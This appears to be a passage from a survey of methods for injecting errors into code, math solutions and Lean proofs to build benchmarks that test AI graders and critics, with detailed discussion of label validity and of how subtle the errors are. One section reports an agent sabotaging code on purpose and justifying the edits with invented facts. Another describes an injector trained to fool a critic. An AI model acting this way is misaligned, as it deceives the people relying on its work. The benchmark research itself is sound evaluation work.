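A model that writes out the whole program can make incidental changes, such as renaming a variable or tidying a loop. In a diff, it has to mark every line it changes, and unmarked lines stay the same. The training data also discouraged unwanted changes. Szalontai and colleagues ran the same code formatter over both versions of each program so that layout differences would not appear as edits, and they discarded pairs with large diffs. Every remaining diff contained both a removal and an addition, so the model never trained on an empty one.

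Szalontai and colleagues trained WizardCoder, a 13-billion-parameter model, to turn correct programs into wrong ones, using mistakes made by people. The examples came from CodeNet, a collection of almost 14 million answers to programming problems, each with the verdict it received. The researchers looked for users who had submitted both a correct program and a similar one that gave wrong answers to the same problem, and found 10,310 such pairs. Many of these users had presumably made the opposite change, correcting a failed attempt.

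MegaBugFix is a benchmark of 12,629 corrupted programs, made by sampling ten diffs for each of 3,438 correct programs and filtering the results. The filter kept a program only if it parsed, failed at least one test, wasn't a duplicate, and was at least 80% similar to the original. About 37% of the samples passed, and the paper doesn't break down the rejections by cause. The filter still checked for programs identical to the original, so the diff format may not have eliminated unchanged programs. The remaining bugs are small, adding an average of 2.1 lines and removing 2.2.

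Szalontai and colleagues asked 13 open-weight models, with up to 32 billion parameters, to repair the programs. The models consistently did worse on MegaBugFix than on the older benchmarks HumanEvalFix, QuixBugs and the Python part of MdEval. The gap was especially large for CodeGemma-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B. The paper attributes the difficulty mainly to the injector's training on real mistakes, but also mentions the larger and more varied set of programs.

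The comparison can't separate these explanations, because the benchmarks contain different programs. MegaBugFix includes 648 corrupted versions of programs from HumanEval, the collection that HumanEvalFix is based on. Comparing scores on those versions alone with scores on HumanEvalFix would have been fairer, because the programs come from the same source, but the paper gives only overall scores. The results also concern repair, and a grader can notice a bug without knowing how to fix it.

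Szalontai and colleagues argue that the bugs are realistic because four small models trained on MegaBugFix, with the HumanEval programs left out, all improved on HumanEvalFix and MdEval. This is weak evidence, since training on unrealistic errors can also help, as it did for *SeaPO*, whose training data included the "fairy theory" answer.

### An injector that plays against a critic

An injector trained on past mistakes doesn't adapt to the grader it is meant to test. *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds a second stage in which the injector competes with a critic, a judge trained to decide whether a single step in a mathematical solution is correct. The main aim is to improve the critic, and the injector supplies its training examples.

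Both start as copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For the injector's first stage, Chen and colleagues took pairs of steps from PRM800K, one correct and one incorrect, that continue the same partial solution. The incorrect steps were natural errors by another model. They showed GPT-4 both steps and asked it to explain how one might turn the correct step into the incorrect one. GPT-4 had to pick one of five error types (logic, calculation, misunderstood conditions, wrong rule or wrong approach) and write as though it had not seen the incorrect step. This gave about 13,000 examples.

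Chen and colleagues then ran the game as follows:

1. A third model, the solver, writes a correct solution, and the program picks one of its steps at random.
2. The injector rewrites that step so that it is wrong.
3. The solver continues several times from the original step and several times from the altered one.
4. The altered step counts as wrong only if the solver reaches the right answer in at least 75% of its attempts from the original step and in none from the altered one.
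5. The critic reads the problem, the partial solution and the altered step, and gives a verdict.

If the critic catches the error, the critic receives a reward of +1 and the injector receives −1. If the critic misses it, the rewards are reversed. The injector also receives −1 if its step fails the solver test, so it isn't rewarded for writing a correct step that the critic accepts. For each round of training, Chen and colleagues gave the injector 2,000 examples of each outcome: a step that failed the solver test, one that passed but that the critic caught, and one that passed and fooled the critic.

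The solver test measures whether a step keeps the solver from reaching the right answer, which isn't quite the same as whether the step is false. If the injector changes "12 ÷ 3 = 4" to "12 ÷ 3 = 5", a solver that continues without correcting the error will reach the wrong answer of 10 dollars every time, and the step passes. If the solver corrects the error even once, the same step fails. A true step could pass if it led the solver into an approach that doesn't work. The result also depends on the number of attempts, which the paper doesn't give. A solver with a one-in-four chance of success from the altered step would fail four attempts in a row 32% of the time, but sixteen in a row only 1% of the time.

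The results show what the game adds to fine-tuning. The last column below multiplies the first two, and gives the share of all altered steps that both passed the solver test and fooled the original critic:

| Injector | Passed the solver test | Of these, fooled the original critic | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 21.5% | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| One round of the game, without the penalty for failing the solver test | 12.1% | 19.6% | 2.4% |
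| Two rounds of the full game | 33.6% | 30.3% | 10.2% |

The full game made the errors more damaging and harder for the critic to catch. The injector already fooled the original critic 32.5% of the time after one round, so most of the second gain seems to have come early. The middle row supports the worry about Premise 1, because training against the critic without the penalty made the injector worse at writing steps that were actually wrong. Chen and colleagues did not measure a model that was only prompted, so the table doesn't show how much the fine-tuning itself contributed. They also don't report which of the five error types became more common.

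The critic's scores on natural errors are a useful check on Premise 2. After two rounds, its average accuracy on steps from ProcessBench rose from 70.8% to 77.7%. For two other sets of steps with human labels, the paper reports correct and wrong steps separately, which allows both error rates to be calculated:

| Test set | Critic | Miss rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | Before the game | 25.8% | 32.2% |
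| PRM800K | After two rounds | 23.1% | 25.2% |
| DeltaBench (long solutions by reasoning models) | Before the game | 36.0% | 54.1% |
| DeltaBench | After two rounds | 47.2% | 31.8% |

The critic improved mostly by rejecting fewer correct steps. On DeltaBench, it missed more natural errors than before, even though it had trained on injected errors that grew harder to catch. Its ability to catch this injector's errors evidently didn't transfer to every kind of natural error.

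Training against an injector that is too weak can also make the critic less accurate. After the first round, the new injector fooled the new critic only 13.2% of the time. When Chen and colleagues added those one-sided games to the training data, the critic's accuracy on ProcessBench fell from 76.8% to 72.0%. They reached the final accuracy of 77.7% by pairing the new injector with the original critic instead.

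*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) describes a similar game, with a reward model in place of the critic. Errors from such games are good for finding a grader's weak points but less suitable for estimating its overall catch rate, because the injector has learned to produce more of the errors that one particular grader misses, even if they are rare in practice.

### Agents that alter whole repositories

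Some projects apply this kind of game to software repositories. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, a single model learns to inject bugs and repair them. When it fails to repair a bug, its attempt can become the next bug. Such a bug is partly natural, since the model was trying to write correct code. *SWE-growth* (2026) trains a separate injector on examples built from real software issues that developers had resolved. A student model then tries to repair the injector's bugs, and a fixed teacher model attempts the same repairs with a similar budget.

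Prompted models have also improved a great deal since the 2024 comparison, and they can now test their own work. *BuggyMLE* (Wu, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent to put bugs into repositories that train machine-learning models. In the largest experiment, the agent was Claude Opus 4.8, a commercial model not specially trained to inject errors. The agent explores the repository and adds plausible bugs wherever they fit, from data loading to model evaluation. The researchers give it no error taxonomy and set only the size of the change, as a required number of files, lines and separate blocks of edited code.

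A script then applies three tests:

- The change must have the required size.
- The altered code must either crash or score clearly worse than the original. "Clearly" means a drop of more than three standard deviations of the original's scores across repeated runs, or at least 10% if that variation is unknown.
- If the code runs to the end, it must still produce a valid score.

If the original code scores 0.90 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.01, the altered version must score below 0.87. If a change fails any of the tests, the agent gets an explanation and can try again, up to five times.

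These tests apply to the change as a whole, so one serious bug could hide several harmless edits. Wu and colleagues therefore sort the edits with a second procedure, the Oracle. It first undoes them one after another, starting with those likely to matter most, until the original score returns. It then applies each edit on its own to the clean repository and runs the code. An edit that causes a crash or a clear drop in the score counts as a real bug, and one that makes no difference counts as a decoy. An edit that does harm only when combined with another would look like a decoy in this second pass.

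Wu and colleagues began their benchmark with 364 edits across 22 repositories, but 97 of the edits (27%) had no material effect on the final test score. Without the Oracle's sorting, a grader that rightly ignored those edits would have seemed to miss more than a quarter of the bugs.

The final score also doesn't reliably show whether a repair is complete. In the benchmark version with ten bugs per repository, Claude Opus 5.5 restored the original score in 64% of the repositories but fixed every bug in only 14%. It had often made up for the remaining bugs with improvements elsewhere, which resembles version (c) of the pen solution.

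To assess realism, Wu and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 rate how plausibly a competent engineer could have made each mistake by accident. It rated nearly half of the bugs 4 or 5 out of 5. A human expert who did not see these ratings judged 27 of 30 randomly chosen bugs plausible in real code. With one expert and 30 bugs, the true share could reasonably be anywhere from about 73% to 98%. The expert also judged only whether each bug could occur, so the mix of bugs could still be very different from the mix engineers usually produce.

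The realistic bugs were the hardest to fix. Claude Sonnet 5 completely removed 16% of the bugs rated 4 or 5, compared with 27% to 28% of those rated lower. All ten models that Wu and colleagues examined in this detail showed the same pattern. In one realistic bug, the code switches a neural network into training mode only once, before the training loop. The first validation check switches that mode off and nothing switches it back on, so part of the network stops updating for 44 of the 45 rounds.

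Many of the realistic bugs are poor choices rather than plain mistakes, such as a setting that lowers the score on one data set. Running the code reveals the lower score, but someone who only reads the code may have no reason to object. It is debatable whether accepting such a change should count as a miss for a grader that can't run the code.

At the other end of the scale, 21 of the 364 edits received a rating of 1. Wu and colleagues describe these as overt sabotage. The agent had damaged the code on purpose and added a comment justifying the change with an invented fact about the data or a software library. A grader could also use these comments to detect the edits. The Oracle can't remove such edits, because sabotage lowers the score just as an honest mistake would. About 7% of the 222 different bugs in the benchmark's versions with one, five and ten bugs per repository still had a rating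 of 1. Wu and colleagues suggest dropping them when a test calls for natural-looking mistakes. Keeping only edits that lower the test score and have a rating of 4 or 5 would leave 125 of the original 364.

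## Checking that the corrupted answer is really wrong

More than a quarter of Wu and colleagues' initial edits did not lower the final score. Premise 1 excludes such cases because it requires the corrupted answer to be wrong and the seed solution to be right. An injected error is therefore valid only if the seed solution meets a standard of correctness, fixed in advance, that the edited answer fails. If the grader compares the two answers directly, the edited one must also be worse overall, because a reader may reasonably prefer a full recipe with one small mistake to a flawless sentence that only describes the dish.

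### Edits that fail the definition

Some "wrong" answers are copies of the right one. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes an extreme case. The model DeepSeek wrote a factual and a false answer about each of several hundred Turkish texts. A limit of five tokens, meant for the judges' one-letter verdicts, also cut off DeepSeek's answers. As a result, 12.2% of the false answers were exact copies of the factual ones, 81.0% broke off inside an opening phrase such as "of course", and the rest were other fragments.

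One judge scored only 61% on these Turkish pairs, written by DeepSeek, because the token limit was too low. With a higher limit, it scored 100%. Ballı at first blamed a weakness in Turkish, and a sample ten times larger seemed to confirm this. But the same judge scored 100% on Turkish pairs written by Gemini, so Ballı blamed the combination of this judge with DeepSeek as the writer. Ballı found the real cause only after reading about twenty of the answers.

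Comparing each corrupted answer with its seed solution, character by character, quickly catches exact copies. In a trial by Ballı, a script meant to change a number in each of 50 sentences left 20 unchanged, and the comparison found all 20. But the comparison misses a copied solution if the text around it has changed. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026), which searched seven benchmarks for wrong labels, gives an example from RM-Bench in which the "correct" and "incorrect" programs contain the same function for measuring a string and differ only in the surrounding text.

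An edit can also replace one correct answer with another, as when "8 dollars" becomes "800 cents". RM-Bench has a pair of one-sentence descriptions of the sorting method Timsort. In the original, Timsort merges sorted runs with "a merge sort-like approach", and in the altered version it uses "a divide-and-conquer approach". Merge sort is a divide-and-conquer method, so the edit added nothing false.

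Version (c) of the pen solution, which has a false line but the right total, is valid under some standards and not others. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), annotators judge the final answer and the reasoning separately. They mark the earliest false statement even if a later line repairs it, so by this standard version (c) has a correct answer and faulty reasoning. *MR-GSM8K* (2023) uses a looser rule to separate positive and neutral steps from negative ones, based on whether the correct result is still attainable after the step. Taken alone, that rule could accept the line 12 ÷ 3 = 5, because the solution still arrives at 8 dollars. But *MR-GSM8K* also has annotators read the whole reasoning path when the final answer is right. The choice of standard matters most on hard problems, where Zheng and colleagues found many wrong steps in solutions with correct final answers.

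Finally, the seed solution may be wrong. GSM8K, a widely used collection of school math problems, includes one about how many apples Marin and Nancy eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The answer is 240, but Land and Bikel found 150 in the answer key, which would be right if Nancy ate only one a day. An injector that altered this solution might accidentally correct it, and the test set would then label a correct answer as wrong.

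Faulty seeds also distort the false rejection rate. In *Beyond Single Bugs*, Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had a model add up to nine security flaws to files from GitHub. They assumed that the files originally had no flaws, so reporting one that was already there counts as a false alarm. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a contract-review system that lost points for correctly flagging that an agreement lacked mandatory tax clauses, because a software bug had marked the agreement as compliant.

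### How strong the checks are

The table ranks the main label checks from strongest to weakest, for answers to which they apply.

| Label check | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Low per answer, once the answer is in a formal language | Whether the formal statement matches the original problem |
| Test execution | Low per answer, but often high to set up | Faults that no test triggers |
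| Human review | Highest per answer | Subtle errors, and errors outside the reviewers' expertise |
| Solver's success rate | Many attempts per answer | False steps that the solver repairs |
| Agreement between models | Lowest | Mistakes that the models share |

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, so a builder can confidently discard any "corrupted" proof that it accepts, as in FormalRewardBench. A rejection is less informative, because the proof may contain a mathematical mistake or may fail only because it uses a name that a newer release has removed. The check also covers few subjects, because most answers are not written in a formal language.

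For ordinary code, the closest equivalent is to run it. In *DELULU*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet change exactly one method, parameter, variable or import in a piece of code. Each type of change should cause its own kind of runtime error. The original had to run without errors, and the altered version had to fail with the expected error. This is stricter than accepting any failure, since a missing package could also make a program crash.

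This precision limits which errors the set can include. Erfanian and colleagues left out off-by-one mistakes and faulty logic because such code often runs without raising an error. Only about 5% of the files they collected could run on their own. About 40% of the pairs from those files passed at the first attempt, and about 75% passed after a model repaired the software environment. Three experts then reviewed the remaining 1,957 pairs. They rejected 6 and rewrote the error in 207 to fit the context better. The low rejection rate suggests the labels were sound, although the experts could see which version was supposed to be wrong.

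Tests for behaviour are less reliable because they cover only some inputs and conditions. Land and Bikel found a JavaScript function in RM-Bench that should return two counts but returns only the second. The benchmark presents it as the correct answer because it passed the tests. Incomplete tests can also lead a builder to discard a corrupted answer that contains a real error, because it still passes every test.

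In *SPC*, Chen and colleagues used a solver's success rate as the check. This requires neither a formal language nor tests, but a stronger solver recovers from more false steps, so the check discards more real errors as models improve.

Agreement between models is the easiest check to apply at scale. Chang, Mao and Qi (2026), in *PADMÉ*, generated and filtered 1,000 pairs of agent records for $23.63. But models can agree on a wrong answer. *Physics* (2025), a set of university problems, looked for faulty reference answers by finding cases where two Qwen models agreed on a different answer. It checked 157 of these by independent derivation and confirmed that only 6 of the references were wrong. Agreement might work better elsewhere, because an earlier audit had probably already removed many faulty references from *Physics*, and two models from different families might share fewer mistakes.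 Still, Land and Bikel flagged about 10% of the factual questions in RewardBench 2, even though Malik and colleagues had kept only answers on which two models agreed.

### Human checking in RM-Bench

Liu and colleagues used human review for the chat part of RM-Bench. They took prompts from AlpacaEval, a collection of general requests to chatbots, and removed 286 that were unrelated to factual knowledge, leaving 519. GPT-4o answered each one and then, given a prompt with many examples, inserted factual errors into its own answers. Annotators checked that the original answer was factually correct and that the altered version contained an error. If either answer failed, they dropped the prompt. According to the text, they kept 183, or 35%.

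The paper doesn't report how many prompts failed on each side, so the loss could come from GPT-4o's original answers, its attempts to spoil them, or both. The figure of 129 prompts in the paper's table of statistics fits the data in circulation better than 183 does. RM-Bench makes three pairs per prompt at each of three difficulty levels, so 129 prompts would give 387 pairs per level and 183 would give 549. Land and Bikel's audit covered between 360 and 375.

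GPT-4o rewrote every answer in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting. At the normal level, both answers in a pair have the same style, while at the hard level the correct answer is plainer or shorter than the wrong one. Liu and colleagues describe the human check before this rewriting but do not mention a second one afterwards.

Land and Bikel tested the resulting labels by running 114 models on almost 21,000 items from the seven benchmarks. They modelled the chance that a model of ability θ agrees with an item's label as

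c + (d − c) / [1 + exp(−a(θ − b))]

Here b is the item's difficulty, a is how sharply agreement changes with ability, c is the level for very weak models and d is the level for very strong ones. They fitted the curve once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. They flagged an item if d = 0 fitted better, which meant that stronger models tended to reject its label. After reading other models' arguments for both sides, GPT-5.4 judged 81% of the flagged items across all the benchmarks to be mislabelled or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the unflagged items.

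In RM-Bench's chat part, they flagged 15% of the easy pairs, 13% of the normal ones and 32% of the hard ones. All three levels come from the same original pairs, so failed injections can't explain the jump at the hard level. Much of it seems to come from correct answers that GPT-4o had shortened too far. For a question about making escargot, the "better" answer is a one-sentence summary, and the "worse" one is a full recipe with measurements and an oven temperature. Even if the recipe contains an error, it is the more useful answer, so the pair fails the requirement that the edited answer be worse overall.

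### What bad labels do to the catch rate

Suppose that a share e of the supposed errors is harmless. Let s be the grader's catch rate on real errors, and f the rate at which it flags harmless items. The test then shows

observed catch rate = (1 − e)s + ef

With s = 0.90, f = 0.10 and e = 0.15, the observed rate is 0.765 + 0.015 = 0.78. The grader seems to miss 22% of the errors but actually misses 10%. In a pairwise test, a grader comparing two equally good answers will pick the seed solution about half the time, so f is about 0.5 and the observed rate rises to about 0.84.

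Bad labels can also reverse a ranking. A second grader with s = 0.88 and f = 0.50 is worse on both measures, but its observed rate is 0.748 + 0.075 = 0.823. It overtakes the first grader because the test gives it credit for rejecting correct answers that are labeled wrong.

A perfect grader, with s = 1 and f = 0, would score only 0.85 on this test, so a much higher score should raise suspicion. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* gives an example from a set of 47 contracts. To match one label, the system had to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. No honest reader would do that, so a perfect score would have been a warning sign. Land and Bikel may have found a real case. The reward model Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the suspect labels, compared with 38% for similar models. They suggest that its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks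 or that its developers may have tuned it to them, but they couldn't tell which.

If e and f are known, the true catch rate is s = (observed rate − ef) / (1 − e). The false rejection rate on untouched seed solutions is a reasonable estimate of f, provided that harmless edits leave no odd traces. Estimating e requires reading a sample. Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 answers from each model, language and prompt, which is enough to reveal a serious fault. If 30% of the answers are bad, a sample of 15 has a more than 99% chance of including at least one. If 5% are bad, a 99% chance requires 90 answers. Measuring e needs a larger sample, and even with 200 answers and a true share of 15%, the margin of error is about five percentage points.

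The formula also suggests another explanation for Pushkar and colleagues' main result. Llama-3.3-70B found 94.4% of the flaws in C files with one injected flaw, but only 46.4% in files with nine. They attribute the drop to models stopping after they find a few flaws, but they describe no check that the injector had added all nine. If f is near zero and the model still caught 94.4% of the real flaws, 51% of the supposed flaws in the nine-flaw files would have to be missing or harmless to explain the whole drop. That seems high, but a smaller share could explain part of it.

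### When a filter removes the hardest errors

Many builders discard an item when a checking model disagrees with its label. The model may disagree because the label is wrong or because the error is too hard for it to find, and discarding hard errors can make a grader look better than it is. Suppose 1,000 items are labelled as errors, but 150 are harmless, 750 are ordinary errors and 100 are very hard errors. A grader catches 725 of the ordinary errors and 40 of the hard ones, so its true catch rate is 765 out of 850, or 90%. It also flags 15 harmless items, so its observed rate is 780 out of 1,000, or 78%. If a filter then removes all the harmless items and 80 of the hard errors, every remaining label is right. But if the grader catches 8 of the 20 remaining hard errors, its observed rate is 733 out of 770, or 95%, which is higher than its true rate on the original errors.

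Chang and colleagues measured what such a filter removes. They told an agent to perform well, acceptably or badly on a criterion such as friendliness, and labelled each pair of records according to these instructions. Two small models then checked the pairs, and either could veto one. Human majority votes on 150 pairs, taken before filtering, give these counts:

| Pairs | Label right | Label wrong |
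|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 110 | 40 |
| Removed by the first model | 14 | 22 |
| Removed by the second model | 8 | 2 |
| Kept | 88 | 16 |

The filters raised the share of correct labels from 73.3% to 84.6%. They removed 60% of the wrong labels but also 20% of the correct ones, and most of the pairs the second model removed were good. It is less clear whether the removed pairs were the hardest. The annotators' average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 2, was only 0.02 higher for the pairs that were kept, which is evidence against a strong bias toward easy pairs. But the sample is small, and pairs that people find easy may still be hard for a model.

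Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared difficulty and label quality directly in *RankJudge*. In each of their pairs, one conversation has a single injected flaw. Automatic checks reduced 1,200 pairs to 821, and removing those on which all judges had the same result left 703. The researchers read 120 of these and found 17 with a wrong or ambiguous label, mostly among the pairs that judges found hardest. They therefore dropped the hardest 5%. This hardly changed the ranking of the 21 judges (the rank correlation was at least 0.997), but each judge's catch rate may still have changed.

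Tang and colleagues also found that a small model trained on the hardest fifth of the pairs scored less than half as high as one trained on the easiest 60%. They see this as further evidence of incorrect labels, though a small model might also learn little from hard pairs with correct labels.

The largest measurement comes from image recognition, where some test builders do the opposite and keep only what models get wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used 50,000 ImageNet pictures that people had relabelled. Overall, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. Among the 1,892 pictures where all 66 classifiers disagreed with the original label, 61% of those labels were wrong. Many of the other pictures showed several objects, and only 204 showed a single object with a correct label. Discarding these 1,892 pictures would therefore remove mostly bad or ambiguous labels, but it would also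 remove the 204 pictures a hard test needs and leave about four fifths of the wrong labels in place.

Land and Bikel's results on text are similar. Every generative model disagreed with the label on 27 items, of which Land and Bikel judged 22 to be mislabelled and 5 to be a matter of taste. But their own method also flagged 6 of 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-written science questions. They assume that these labels are correct and that stronger models chose a plausible wrong option. A filter based on this method would discard such questions too.

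The number of models that must object before an item is discarded therefore matters. In *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, Brodley and Friedl (2011) found that filters that discard an example only when every classifier objects rarely lose good examples, while majority filters lose more good examples but also catch more bad ones. Chang and colleagues' rule is stricter than a majority vote, since a single objection is enough to discard an item.

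A filter can also favour the model that runs it, by removing items that this model gets wrong. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports the reverse for sets that keep hard examples, where the model used as the filter nearly always falls in the ranking. In Tang and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5 both wrote and checked the conversations, and ranked second as a judge. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The filter may have contributed to these changes, but so may each model's preference for its own writing.

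Human filtering can also remove hard errors. Sun and colleagues excluded solutions that had a wrong final answer but no mistake the annotators could find. The answer key was probably faulty for some of these, but others may have contained errors too subtle for three readers. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* keeps wrong answers without a clearly locatable error in a separate category. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test set for reasoning about sound, uses disagreement between two models to decide which solutions need closer human review. A third person settles disputes between reviewers, and a solution is discarded only if all three differ. But where the models disagree most, reviewers first discard solutions with poor reasoning or unreliable model labels, which may remove some of the hardest errors.

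## How hard an injected error is to notice

Premise 2 requires injected errors to be similar in kind to natural ones and about as hard to notice, but filters can discard the errors that are hardest to notice.

The **subtlety** of an error is how hard it is for a grader to notice, given the problem and the whole answer. It depends on the grader. A pharmacist may see at once that two drugs should not be combined, while another careful reader has no reason to object. To estimate subtlety, one can show the corrupted answer to a group of graders and count how many accept it. The same graders should also see the seed solution, to measure how often they reject a correct answer.

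Test builders rarely know how subtle an error will be when they write the prompt. They usually specify something easier to control, such as how large the edit is, how serious its consequences are, or what text surrounds it.

### Size, gravity and camouflage

Changing the last line of the pen solution to 4 × 2 = 9 alters one character, and almost any grader will notice the error. Version (b), which treats the price of three pens as the price of one, changes every line, but its arithmetic is correct, so a grader has to go back to the question to find the error.

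In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) give some evidence that moderate rewrites are harder to notice than small edits. They had a model replace one step in each of 450 correct solutions with a plausible step that did not follow. The judge o4-mini then read the earlier steps and the altered one. It caught 93% of number swaps and 95% of operator swaps, such as "subtract 19x" for "add 19x", but only 81% of moderate rewrites, which kept between 50% and 80% of the original wording. It missed seven of just 37 moderate rewrites, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger. The steps that o4-mini wrongly accepted also contained fewer mathematical symbols, perhaps because a claim in words is harder to check against the earlier lines.

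How serious an error is depends on what happens if someone acts on the answer, which is separate from how hard the error is to notice. A letter that gives a dose in milligrams instead of micrograms could kill a patient, yet a tired reader may miss the mistake. If the same letter is dated 31 February, the mistake is obvious but probably harmless. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a study of medical answers, sets separate requirements for the two properties. An injected error must be able to change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and the prose alone must not make it obvious.

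Many severity scales, like *SeaPO*'s, do not separate how serious an error is from how hard it is to notice. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) injected 357 errors into 30 scientific papers and labelled them subtle, clear or blatant. In mathematics, the scale runs from a wrong sign on a minor term to an equation whose units make no sense. For general issues, it runs from a typo to a contradiction between the abstract and the body. A reviewer can spot a typo without understanding the paper, but may leave it out of the report because it is trivial.

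Nearly all the systems that Zubeldia and colleagues tested detected a larger share of the errors at more blatant levels. The strongest found between 57% and 73% of the subtle errors, while two small models trained on review data missed almost all errors, even blatant ones. The systems ranked in much the same order at every level.

Camouflage is text that makes an error look correct. For example, the false division "12 ÷ 3 = 5 groups" can be rewritten as "The pens come in threes, so we divide by three and check that none are left over: 12 ÷ 3 = 5 groups." A grader that does the division will reject both versions, but one that responds to careful-sounding prose may accept the second.

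A correct answer can also look wrong. *MathAdv* (2026) showed models short pieces of Lean code that appear to state nonsense but are formally valid. Some exploit the arbitrary value that Lean assigns to the first element of an empty list. Every piece compiled. GPT-5.5 correctly predicted this 58% of the time, and DeepSeek's models only 4%. The test shows how strongly models rely on whether a statement looks reasonable. It doesn't measure how well they tell valid code from invalid code, because a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%.

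Even ordinary correct text makes an error harder to find, because the grader has to search for it. When Mittal and Arike gave o4-mini the full solution instead of pointing it to one step, it flagged 94% of the altered solutions but also 40% of the unaltered ones. Its J, which is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, fell from 0.82 to 0.54. It identified the altered step in only 68% of the altered solutions.

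### Five kinds of wrong proof

Ulusan and colleagues compared several ways of making an error hard to notice. FormalRewardBench, published in May 2026, contains 250 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer to a theorem in Lean 4. The theorems come from MiniF2F, a collection of 488 olympiad-level problems in formal language. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, a model trained to write Lean proofs, supplied the correct proofs. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote or edited the incorrect answers using five strategies, each of which accounts for 50 pairs:

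- **Minimal edit.** Change one small thing in a correct proof, ideally one to three characters.
- **Justification.** Take a proof that already fails and add comments that explain its steps as if they were valid.
- **Python substitution.** Answer with a Python program instead of a Lean proof.
- **Forced mistake.** Write a proof that contains a mistake typical of language models, such as applying the wrong lemma.
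- **Verbose proof.** Write a long proof with many intermediate steps and sophisticated techniques.

There were three candidates for each theorem and strategy. Each had to parse as Lean code and then fail the type checker, the part of Lean that decides whether a proof is valid. The Python programs skipped these checks. Another filter removed candidates that failed for superficial reasons, such as an unexpected symbol. For each strategy, Ulusan and colleagues drew 50 surviving pairs at random and read ten of them.

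The paper illustrates the minimal edit with a very simple theorem. It assumes h1, that a < b, and h2, that b < c, and has to prove that a < c. The correct proof and the altered one are:

```
lt_trans h1 h2    (correct)
lt_trans h2 h1    (wrong)
```

The lemma `lt_trans` takes a proof that x < y, followed by a proof that y < z, and returns a proof that x < z. In the correct version, the first argument is h1, which proves a < b, and the second is h2, which proves b < c. After the swap, the first fact ends with c but the second begins with a, so Lean reports a type mismatch. In ordinary mathematics, the two facts can be cited in either order, so noticing the error requires knowing the order in which `lt_trans` takes its arguments.

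Another example in the paper shows how hard it is to judge Lean code by eye. The sample verbose proof ends with `linarith`, a command that proves linear equations and inequalities. A comment marks this as an error because `linarith` supposedly can't prove n + 0 = n. It normally can, so Lean would probably accept this "wrong" proof. The benchmark's own Lean pairs are more reliable because the type checker tested both proofs.

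### How the scoring works

Ulusan and colleagues scored each grader in two ways. In one, pointwise scoring, the grader rates each proof separately and succeeds if the correct one gets the higher rating. A tie counts as a failure, which is a particular problem for minimal edits because the two proofs are almost identical.

In pairwise scoring, the grader sees both proofs and picks the better one, then does so again with the order reversed. It succeeds only if it picks the correct proof both times. A grader that guesses independently each time succeeds ½ × ½ = 25% of the time. One that always picks the first proof scores 0%, and one that arbitrarily prefers one proof and picks it both times scores 50% on average.

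Requiring a judge to pick the correct proof in both orders makes a large difference to its score. Opus 4.5 picked the correct proof in 85.0% of pairs when it came first and 69.7% when it came second, but in both orders for only 59.8%. It was wrong in both orders for about 5% of pairs, and its choice depended on the order for the remaining 35%. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B scored 94.9% with the correct proof first and 9.8% with it second, because it picked the first proof over 90% of the time.

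The paper concludes that most models do no better than chance, but 17 of the 26 models scored above 25% in the pairwise test, which is the chance level for independent guesses. The conclusion would fit a baseline of 50%.

The table shows pairwise scores for twelve of the graders, in percent:

| Grader | Type of model | Minimal edit | Justification | Python | Forced mistake | Verbose proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
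| Claude Opus 4.5 | Frontier | 46 | 52 | 72 | 50 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Frontier | 42 | 32 | 56 | 42 | 42 |
| GPT-5.2 | Frontier | 26 | 40 | 38 | 46 | 36 |
| Selene-1-70B | Judge | 44 | 44 | 96 | 18 | 20 |
| LMUnit-72B | Judge | 32 | 24 | 94 | 12 | 22 |
| CompassJudger-14B | Judge | 28 | 34 | 100 | 12 | 2 |
| RISE-Judge-7B | Judge | 16 | 40 | 96 | 8 | 0 |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | Judge | 22 | 10 | 80 | 6 | 10 |
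| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | General | 32 | 44 | 94 | 14 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | General | 22 | 12 | 72 | 22 | 12 |
| Gödel-Prover-V2-32B | Prover | 8 | 28 | 46 | 18 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | Prover | 2 | 6 | 16 | 12 | 10 |

Which strategy produces the errors that are hardest to notice depends on the grader. Ulusan and colleagues call forced mistakes and verbose proofs the hardest, and most of the judge models did worst on one of these. But Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did worst on minimal edits, and Sonnet 4.5 did worst on justifications.

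CompassJudger-14B scored 100% on Python programs and 2% on verbose proofs. The order of the proofs can't be the main reason, because under pointwise scoring the model still rated the correct proof higher in only 12% of the verbose pairs. It seems to rate elaborate proofs highly whether or not they are correct. Con-J-Qwen2-7B, a judge model half the size, did much better on the verbose pairs, scoring 62% in the pointwise test, slightly more than Opus 4.5.

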